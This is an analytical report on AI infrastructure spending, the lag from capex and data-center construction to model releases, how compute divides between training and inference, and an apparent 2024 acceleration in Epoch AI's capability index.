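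Chip components are a small part of hyperscaler spending. The four chip designers spent $52 billion on them in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The 2025 total equals about an eighth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent on capex that year, and other customers bought some of the chips. But a component shortage can leave hyperscalers with data center buildings and power equipment and no chips to put in them.

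Power became the more prominent concern in 2026, though memory stayed scarce. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) called power the primary resource constraint and noted that Microsoft and Amazon now describe new capacity in gigawatts instead of chips. Each added at least one gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025. That may have been little faster than before for Amazon's cloud division, which had added 3.8 gigawatts over the preceding 12 months, an average of 0.95 a quarter, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025).

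The most important limit differs by company. Shipments of Google's chips kept growing despite the memory shortage. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, because the newer chips are also more powerful.

When packaging or memory runs short, a company receives its chips late and records the spending late, so its published capex already reflects the delay. A power shortage can hold up chips that the company has already received and recorded, in which case capex rises on schedule but the compute comes late. As power replaces components as the limit, the gap between reported capex and usable compute should grow.

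### Two sites begun in the same spring

xAI and the Stargate partners each started a very large AI site around May 2024. xAI's first model from its site came out 14 months before the first model that OpenAI has publicly tied to Stargate.

| Milestone | Colossus (Memphis) | Stargate (Abilene) |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | about May 2024 | May–June 2024 |
| First chips arrive | July 2024 | June 2025 |
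| First large section running | about September 2024 | September 2025 |
| First model publicly tied to the site | Grok 3, February 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
| Start of work to that model | about 9 months | about 23 months |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, completed Colossus and its more than 100,000 H100s in 122 days. It began training 19 days after the first rack arrived. The company saved most of the time by moving into an existing factory building. It had also tried to work with Oracle's cloud service for Grok 3 but, according to Epoch AI, chose to buy its own chips to speed things up. Epoch AI gives one to two years as the usual time for a project of this kind, so Colossus shows what is possible and is a poor guide to what most companies achieve.

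Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the clearing of the bare land at Abilene to May 2024, and the developer, Crusoe, says construction began in June. Crusoe had power in the first two buildings within a year. Oracle began delivering Nvidia's GB200 systems in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building was operational in September. The chips came in stages. DCD's *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* reported an early plan to have 16,000 of the 64,000 in place by the end of that summer, so a large cluster would have been working only some time after the first delivery.

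OpenAI says in *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* that it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), OpenAI released the model on April 23, 2026, ten months after the first chips arrived and about seven months after the first building began operating. "Trained" could mean pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. If OpenAI pretrained the model elsewhere, these intervals understate how long a complete training cycle takes on new chips.

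The site may also have contributed to earlier models. According to Nvidia, OpenAI used GB200 systems alongside older chips for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and used only GB200 systems for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Some of that work could have taken place in Abilene, where Crusoe reported early training runs, or at another site with the same hardware. A separate Nvidia post describes a cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs that the two companies brought into service together. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* gives a maximum of 50,000 per building, so two Abilene buildings would hold a cluster of that size. If GPT-5.2 used Abilene, the lag from the first chips to a released model was six months instead of ten.

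Most of the Abilene site was not used for GPT-5.5. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's working capacity on April 22, the day before the release, because a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were running. That is about a quarter of the 824 megawatts of computing equipment that Epoch AI lists for the site in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the whole site at $31.2 billion, so GPT-5.5 could have used equipment and buildings worth $7 billion to $8 billion. Work on the other six buildings began in March 2025, so their owners had paid for up to 13 months of construction that had no effect on this model.

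The correction also shows that dates taken from satellite images can be wrong. Earlier that spring, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* had counted four of the eight buildings as operational, twice as many as Oracle's post implied. Epoch AI changed its date for 600 megawatts from April 1 to late May. An error of almost two months hardly affects a two-year lag, but it is large compared with the seven months between the first building's start and GPT-5.5.

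### Late deliveries in 2026

The remaining buildings at Abilene also fell behind. In spring 2025 the developers expected all six to go live by mid-2026. By April 2026, Epoch AI had moved its estimate for the last two from July to November. The delay of four or five months lengthened those buildings' original schedule by a quarter to a third.

A different kind of delay led Microsoft to cut its guidance by $5 billion in October 2026. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, attributed the cut to late "GPU-as-a-Service" contracts, under which Microsoft rents working GPUs from other companies. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay* reports that some of this capacity moved to the second half of Microsoft's fiscal year (January to June 2027). *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that quarterly capex also fell short of the more than $50 billion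 Microsoft had told investors in July to expect. Shares of CoreWeave and Nebius, two specialist cloud companies that sell Microsoft computing power, fell after the announcement, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*.

Late deliveries reduced Microsoft's capex, so the company evidently records at least some of these contracts only when the capacity arrives, as it would a finance lease. Such a delay postpones the spending and the compute together, and the lag between them doesn't change. When a company's own building is late, most of the spending is already in its accounts, so the lag grows. Anyone comparing capex with model releases would see late deliveries in the spending figures, but not late construction.

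Another cloud supplier, IREN, was further from its target. It earned $200 million from AI cloud services in its latest quarter, an annual rate of $800 million, and postponed its target of more than $4 billion a year into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Mint cites electricity shortages and local opposition as obstacles across the industry, but no documented evidence links them to either company's delay.

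Some projects finished early. Microsoft said on its April 2026 call that its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin had come online that month, six weeks ahead of schedule. That was still slightly later than Epoch AI's forecast, which had the first phase opening in March. The documented delays amount to months, and Microsoft's cut was only 3% of its planned spending for the year. These delays and the cut justify a wider range for the lag but not a different typical value.

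### Short, typical and long lags

The table combines these durations, in months. Most of the short values are based on Colossus and most of the typical ones on Abilene. Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to first operation, within Epoch AI's range of one to two years for an ordinary data center. The 36 months in the last column is Epoch AI's upper estimate for very large sites. The other long values are rough allowances for sold-out components, late power and extended testing.

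| Interval | Short | Typical | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip order to delivery | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Chip delivery to operation | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Start of construction to first operation | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| First operation to model release | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Chips recorded in capex to model release | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| First building payment to model release | 9 | 23 | 48 |

The last two rows are sums of earlier rows. A company records chips on delivery, so their lag is the time to operation plus the time to release. The lag for buildings is the construction time, which already includes installing the chips, plus the time to release. Counting from the decision to order chips adds the first row and brings their typical lag to 16 months.

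Suppose a company paid $100 million in February 2024 and divided it as Alphabet did in 2026, with $65 million for servers that had just arrived and $35 million for the start of a new data center. In the typical case, the servers would be running by May 2024 and would contribute to a model released in December 2024. That release would come in August 2024 in the short case and August 2025 in the long case. The new data center would typically open in June 2025. The first model to use it would typically appear in January 2026, but could appear as early as November 2024 or as late as February 2028.

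Some construction spending in early 2024 went to existing sites. Money spent that February on a half-finished data center would typically contribute to a released model about 15 months later, in May 2025. If the company had only ordered its servers in February 2024, the typical release date would move from December 2024 to June 2025. New chips could also have taken over customers' requests, freeing older chips for training before any of these dates. Otherwise, even the fastest case puts the release four months after April 2024, Epoch AI's date for the start of faster growth in the ECI.

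## How much of the new computing capacity went to training frontier models?

The final training runs of frontier models probably used about 2% of the world's AI compute in 2025. With experiments and other research included, the share was roughly a fifth. Nobody publishes these figures, so they have to be estimated from who owns the chips, which developers use them, and how those developers divide them among jobs.

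### Owners and users

The four hyperscalers and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their holdings grew almost entirely because the world total grew, and their larger share added only about 7% a year.

Hyperscalers don't publish full counts of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then assigns them to buyers. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. By those estimates, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each. Epoch AI assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to those companies.

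The result is more reliable for the group than for any one company. Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025, and Nvidia's statements only sometimes include Meta. For Oracle in 2024, Epoch AI had a single research firm's count of 125,000 chips. It also raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales to about 13% for 2025, because a constant share would have meant that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its fast-growing capex on Nvidia's chips. Meta's chip count therefore depends partly on the spending data, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

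OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google and Meta own large fleets of chips but use much of them for cloud customers or for choosing the ads and posts that people see. The table gives estimates of actual use at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates cover research, training and inference.

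| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert power into compute. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, divides the power by what each type draws, and adds up the chips' performance. For Anthropic, it relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor and not a neutral source, but Amazon's chips at two large campuses would alone give Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000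 H100-equivalents, so a total above one million is plausible. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI has to judge how the parent company divides its chips, and the uncertainty intervals are wide.

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, though not all were running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were in operation and the share rises to 51%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the share was probably under half, which holds unless installation is slow. (Slow installation would also lower the estimates for the developers, because fewer of their chips would be the newest type, so 51% is probably too high.)

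The two leading start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, got a disproportionate share of the capacity added in 2025. Together they had about 0.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 2.9 million a year later. If the world's working stock tripled to 16 million over that year, they got about a fifth of the increase, although they had started with only about a ninth of the stock.

### Training, experiments and inference

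A developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, according to Epoch AI. In practice, such a developer uses most of that computing capacity for other purposes.

The most detailed estimate covers OpenAI in 2024. Using press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. It also estimated that renting chips for the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025 would have cost about $500 million, a tenth of R&D compute spending and about 7% of the total. The rest of the R&D compute spending went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released.

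The one-tenth figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The investor documents included projections for the last months of 2024. They also spread $1 billion of research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If it meant three, R&D spending was $6 billion and the share spent on final runs falls to about 8%. The cost of the largest run, for GPT-4.5, is even less certain. Multiplying Epoch AI's low values for cluster size, duration and price gives $130 million, while its high values give $1.2 billion. For the early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the model they started from.

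Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the share prospectuses of the latter two. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% in their figure for OpenAI. The pattern of final runs taking a minority of spending seems fairly general, although the sample is only three companies and only OpenAI was working at the frontier. The final runs' share of the FLOP was probably larger than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

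OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas R&D took nearly three-quarters of its spending in 2024. Its total compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, but allowing for R&D's smaller share, its R&D compute grew only about threefold. Growth in a developer's total compute can therefore overstate growth in the compute it has for improving its models.

At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of compute spending that went to training, research and internal use rose. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* takes its figures from the company's IPO prospectus. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve customers and at most $640 million to provide free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal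 use. The same calculation for a year earlier gives $1.2 billion out of $2.33 billion, or about half. Spending on these uses grew nearly fivefold over the year, while total spending grew 3.8-fold.

Internal use includes running Claude for the company's own work, so the 66% is not all training. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose the split between training and research. It said customers consistently wanted more than it could supply, so it presumably gave up some sales to keep so much compute for itself.

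The five developers used about 38% of the world's working AI compute. If half of that went to R&D, as at OpenAI in 2025, R&D took 19% of the world total. If a tenth of R&D compute went to final training runs, those runs took 1.9%. Applying Anthropic's R&D share of 66% to all five developers would raise these figures to 25% and 2.5%. The one-tenth share is the weakest part of the calculation because it comes from one frontier developer in 2024. But even if it has tripled since then, final runs would take only about 6% of the world's AI compute.

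### Did training compute start growing faster after 2023?

The available figures don't show a clear change in how fast training compute is growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, estimates that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. It attributes the growth mainly to larger supercomputers, the biggest of which had more than 100,000 chips by early 2025. Epoch AI estimates growth of four- to fivefold a year for frontier language models.

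At the top of that range, a rise in annual growth in training compute from 4.1-fold to fivefold would make a capability trend only 14% steeper, because the slope depends on the logarithm of the growth factor. Doubling the slope would require training compute to grow about 17-fold a year. Even the 14% increase may not be real, since the two growth figures cover different sets of models.

The biggest sites grew at a similar pace. Colossus had just over 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, a growth rate of about 3.4-fold a year. This compares only two sites, and Anthropic may never have used the whole campus for a single training run.

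Epoch AI's main estimate is that OpenAI's total compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025. The apparent mild acceleration could come entirely from rounding. OpenAI's figure of 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023 could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so its power capacity may have grown between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold in 2024. An alternative estimate based on cloud spending puts growth in computing power at 3.2-fold for 2025. The disclosures also begin at the end of 2023, so there is no earlier growth rate for comparison.

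Anthropic's accounts go back slightly further, though only in dollars. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It spent $7.33 billion in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Spending therefore grew between five- and sixfold in 2024, and growth slowed in 2025 before picking up again in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, spending reached nearly $10 billion, more than in the first half of the year and about four times the quarterly average for the second half of 2025. Higher prices may explain some of the recent increase. Rental rates for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic pays more per unit for capacity it rents at short notice.

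The largest gap in the record is how much compute was used to train each model. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned that it had limited data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025. Training compute can't be inferred from a developer's budget, because a developer can spend more on research while spending less on a particular model. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 even though Epoch AI put its R&D compute budget at a projected $9 billion, up from $5 billion. Budgets suggest continued fast growth in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 total, but the amount for any one training run is not public.

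The supply of chips surged in 2023, when Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that growth had since slowed, with the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year.

### How training compute can outgrow capex

Hyperscaler capital spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year, while OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. The table breaks down the difference between the two rates.

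| Quantity | Growth per year | Reason for the increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex | 1.7-fold | |
| Computing power at constant shares of capex | 2.2-fold | Chips deliver about 30% more per dollar each year |
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5- to 2.7-fold | Probably a larger share of capex going to chips |
| World stock of AI compute | about 3-fold | Recent purchases are large compared with the old stock |
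| OpenAI's compute | about 4-fold | A larger share of the world's stock |

After a surge in chip purchases, the total stock of compute can grow faster than purchases for a few years. Suppose buyers add 1, 4, 10 and 25 units of compute in four successive years, bringing the stock to 1, 5, 15 and 40 units. Purchases grow 2.5-fold in both the third and fourth years, but the stock grows threefold and then 2.7-fold because purchases jumped fourfold in the second year. If purchases keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at that rate too. Epoch AI puts the average growth of the world's AI compute since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, compared with about threefold in 2025. A slowdown like this is to be expected after the surge of 2023.

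Better chips can keep adding to growth as long as they keep improving, but the old trend already included a 30% improvement every year, so chips will raise the growth rate only if they start improving faster. There is some sign of this for running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of running a model, so the compute available for it may have grown faster than the number of H100-equivalents. This is a guess, because agents serving customers may use hardware differently from a training run.

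A developer can also give each final training run a larger share of its compute. If its total compute quadruples each year and the share going to its largest run doubles, that run uses eight times as much compute as the previous year's. This makes the capability trend 50% steeper, since the logarithm of 8 is 1.5 times the logarithm of 4, but the effect lasts only while the share keeps doubling. A developer that starts with a tenth of its R&D compute in the largest run can double that share only three times, to 80%. Well before then, it would have too little compute left for the experiments that improve its next model.

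Longer runs have a similar limit, because a developer that starts earlier starts with fewer chips. In another invented example, a cluster grows from 100,000 to 400,000 chips over a year. The developer wants a finished model at the end of that year and trains it only on the chips it has when the run begins.

| Length of run | Chips at the start | Compute used, in chip-months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 252,000 | 1.01 million |
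| 6 months | 200,000 | 1.20 million |
| 9 months | 141,000 | 1.27 million |
| 12 months | 100,000 | 1.20 million |

Extending the run from four months to nine yields only 26% more compute, and extending it further loses some of that gain. The best length is about 8.7 months (one year divided by the natural logarithm of 4). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained for 90 to 165 days, so OpenAI had little left to gain from longer runs. A developer that can add chips partway through would do somewhat better than the table suggests, but it would still be using compute that could have gone to the next model.

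The last source of extra growth is a larger share of the world's chips. Some of that share comes from other frontier developers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, which increased Anthropic's compute but not the frontier developers' combined total. Most of the room for growth is in capacity that no leading developer uses yet. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would double their share in about two and a half years and use about 80% of all AI compute within five.

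## Did combined benchmark scores start rising faster?

The best combined benchmark scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI has found this in three analyses of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though part of the change comes from an unusually slow year after GPT-4. Since the 2024 acceleration, scores have risen at a steady rate, with no sign of a second acceleration up to September 2026.

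### Why one benchmark can't show a long trend

A benchmark can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. Models below that range all score close to 0% and models above it all score close to 100%, even if some are better than others. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get almost everything right and further progress no longer shows in their scores.

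A test designer can widen the range of ability a benchmark measures by mixing easy and hard questions, but the scores get noisier. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a benchmark with 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the score is precise for models near that level and uninformative for much weaker or stronger ones. If the difficulty varies widely, only a few questions test any one level.

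### How the index joins many benchmarks

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks of very different difficulty, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Each model gets a number C for its ability. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a discrimination a, which sets how quickly scores on it rise with ability. A logistic (S-shaped) curve turns these three numbers into the score that the model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

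A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a high a, the curve is steep and the benchmark saturates quickly. (On a multiple-choice test with four options, the curve starts near 25% instead of 0%, because a model can guess.)

Suppose an older benchmark has a difficulty of 125, a newer one has a difficulty of 145, and both have a discrimination of 0.2. The table gives the expected scores of five invented models.

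| Model's ability | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 125 | 50% | 2% |
| 135 | 88% | 12% |
| 145 | 98% | 50% |
| 155 | 99.8% | 88% |

Ability rises by 10 points at every step, but the score on the older benchmark rises by 38 percentage points twice, then by 10, then by less than 2. Progress would wrongly appear to have stalled if we looked only at the older benchmark, or to have accelerated sharply if we looked only at the newer one.

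In practice nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so they have to be estimated from the scores. The model in the middle row scored 88% on the older benchmark, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 12% on the newer one, which puts it 10 points below. The newer benchmark must be 20 points harder. If a later model takes only the newer benchmark and scores 50%, it is 20 points better than an earlier model that scored 50% on the older one, even though the two never took the same test. Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks at once. For example, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 links two real benchmarks, because it scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

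Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other anchor values would change both slopes by the same factor, leaving their ratio the same. A deeper objection is that the spacing of the points has no natural unit, which is also true of METR's time horizons. The calculation also assumes nothing about how ability changes over time or with training compute, as Ho and colleagues point out, so a steeper trend can't simply be a result of such an assumption.

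The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Epoch AI names three: developers can tune models to particular tests, few tests resemble real work, and scores vary with how the evaluator runs the model. A single number also hides differences between skills. Anthropic computes its own version, which includes internal benchmarks, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

### Two joined lines with a bend in April 2024

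In December 2025 Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to four years of ECI scores. The data covered 149 models, 17 of which had the highest score so far when they came out. Epoch AI found the best pair of lines for each of 5,000 possible breakpoints and kept the breakpoint with the smallest squared errors, which was April 8, 2024. The frontier gained 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

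Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both. The BIC values correspond to odds of about 6 to 1 in favor of two lines, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 frontier points 2,000 times, two lines scored better in about 90% of the samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

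The 90% intervals for the two slopes don't overlap. They run from 6 to 11 points a year before the break and from 13 to 18 after it, with the later slope 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. For comparison, a single line through the whole period has a slope of about 12 points a year. (That is a conversion from the original paper's scale, on which the yearly gain equals the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.)

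The date is much less certain. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, to August 19, 2024. The interval ends three weeks before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, even though Epoch AI considers them the likely cause of the acceleration. This may be because the method fits two joined lines, which can't jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain in September 2024, the fitted line would have to steepen earlier to reach the new level in time.

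One of the 17 points also seems to have the wrong date. In the December data, Gemini 1.5 Pro has a score of 132.3 and a release date in May 2024. Epoch AI's newer data include two versions of this model, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from September with a score of 132.7. The December entry looks like the September version's score with the May version's date. With so few points, an error like this can move the breakpoint, so I would not rely on its exact day or even its month.

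In its December analysis, Epoch AI compared two lines meeting at a bend only with a single straight line, so it did not show whether a smooth upward curve would fit better than the bend.

### Eight curves tested on later data

Epoch AI studied this question in April 2026 by fitting eight curves to each of four capability measures. One was a straight line. Two allowed abrupt changes, one with a line that could bend once and the other with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five curved upward smoothly, ranging from a very slight curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

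The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index of scores on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning coding tasks. Epoch AI built the last two with the same kind of logistic curve as the ECI, but fitted it to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks.

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later models. It fitted the curve to the data up to some date, measured the errors on what came next, then added one more observation and repeated. The main criterion was the typical error over the following six months, but it also calculated errors for the next data point and for 3, 9 and 12 months.

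A simple version of the test shows why a single line did poorly. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024. A straight line through these two scores rises 3 points a year and predicts a best score of about 131.5 for mid-December 2024. OpenAI's o1, released that month, scored 142.7, 11 points above the prediction.

Three of the four measures accelerated. Across those three, the pair of separate lines predicted best, with both a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models, but several smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures. Epoch AI tested whether another curve would come out ahead when it dropped single observations or a tenth of the days at a time. It concluded that the data aren't enough to determine a precise growth rate. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that it did so in one step.

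The separate lines also had an advantage over the smooth curves, because the researchers already knew that reasoning models had been important when they decided to split the data that way. The three measures that accelerated are not fully independent, since FrontierMath and the competition problems contribute to both the ECI and the mathematics index.

### Whether it matters how releases are counted

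Most trend analyses count only models that set a new record, with one data point for each. If a developer divides one advance among four releases, a fit that weights every record equally gives that period four times the weight. The effect could be large on the ECI, where GPT-4 was the only record-setter for almost a year from March 2023, and then four models set records between late February and late June 2024.

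Epoch AI repeated the April study with the data prepared in four ways. The first used every record-setting model. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third gave each day the best score achieved so far, and the fourth took daily values from straight lines drawn between consecutive records. The daily versions give a month with few releases as much weight as a month with many. The overall conclusions were the same in all four, so the acceleration isn't a result of developers releasing models more often.

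### The measure that did not accelerate

A single straight line predicted scores best on WeirdML V2. In this benchmark, models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and for questions on which even a perfect model would score below 100%. For example, if guessing gives 20% on a question and the highest achievable accuracy is 90%, an accuracy of 55% is halfway between the two and counts as 50%.

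Epoch AI offers two explanations. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on working under such tight limits, so the gains seen elsewhere may not carry over. Alternatively, the index may have too little data from before reasoning models to reveal an acceleration.

The second explanation is stronger than it first appears. Each test needed a minimum amount of data before it could start making predictions. Predictions started in June 2024 for the ECI, three months before the first reasoning models, and in January 2025 for WeirdML V2, four months after them. The WeirdML test therefore did not check whether the old trend would have predicted the first reasoning models, which is where the single line failed so badly on the ECI. The WeirdML result is better treated as a lack of confirmation that scores began rising faster than as evidence that progress was steady.

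The first explanation matters more for the role of spending. More compute for every stage of training should help with most tasks, including unusual ones, whereas reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers should help mainly with problems of that kind. If WeirdML V2 really kept its old pace, that would suggest the acceleration came from a change in training methods rather than a general increase in resources.

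Because the other three measures lean toward mathematics and programming, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Later results show how uneven capabilities can be. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model an overall ECI of 166, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. Both results come from a single point in time, so they don't show how fast performance on such work is improving. But they make it risky to assume that the acceleration on the ECI applies equally to everything people want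 AI to do.

### Fourteen points a year against six

The slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models come from a September 2026 update of the study's ECI results. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each group, using only the models that had set a record within their group (13 reasoning and 10 non-reasoning models).

These two lines don't have to meet, so the gap between them also measures the size of the jump. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other line was at about 132.6. The gap of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. By the end of February 2025, it had grown to more than 8 points because the reasoning line was steeper.

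Epoch AI classified all models up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and all later models as reasoning. The non-reasoning line therefore stops in early 2025 and can't show how fast models without reasoning training would have improved after that with more compute and better data.

### The slow year after GPT-4

The apparent size of the acceleration depends on how fast progress was before it, which is the least certain part of the record. The table gives the average yearly gain between pairs of models. The first two rows use Epoch AI's December 2025 scores, and the others use its September 2026 scores.

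| From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 7 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 11 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 15 |

GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, which Epoch AI describes as a record run, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. In the reasoning series, no record lasted longer than about three and a half months. A year with almost no gain flattens any trend line that includes it and makes the gains that follow look like a sharp acceleration.

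Non-reasoning models gained 11 points in the year after Claude 3 Opus, nearly as fast as reasoning models later did. They averaged only 6 points a year overall because their scores stood still before rising rapidly. Part of the 2024 acceleration was therefore the end of a pause, and it began several months before the first reasoning models, so the release of o1 doesn't explain the whole change. Heavier reinforcement learning may have helped non-reasoning models too, since Epoch AI says the division between the two groups isn't clean.

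The standstill may be partly measurement error. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 121.9. If the original GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its interval, non-reasoning models gained about 8.6 points a year between it and GPT-4.5, instead of the 5.8 calculated from the two central scores. That is still well below 14. GPT-4 would also have kept its lead until January 2024, when a version of GPT-4 Turbo that scored 126.0 enters the data.

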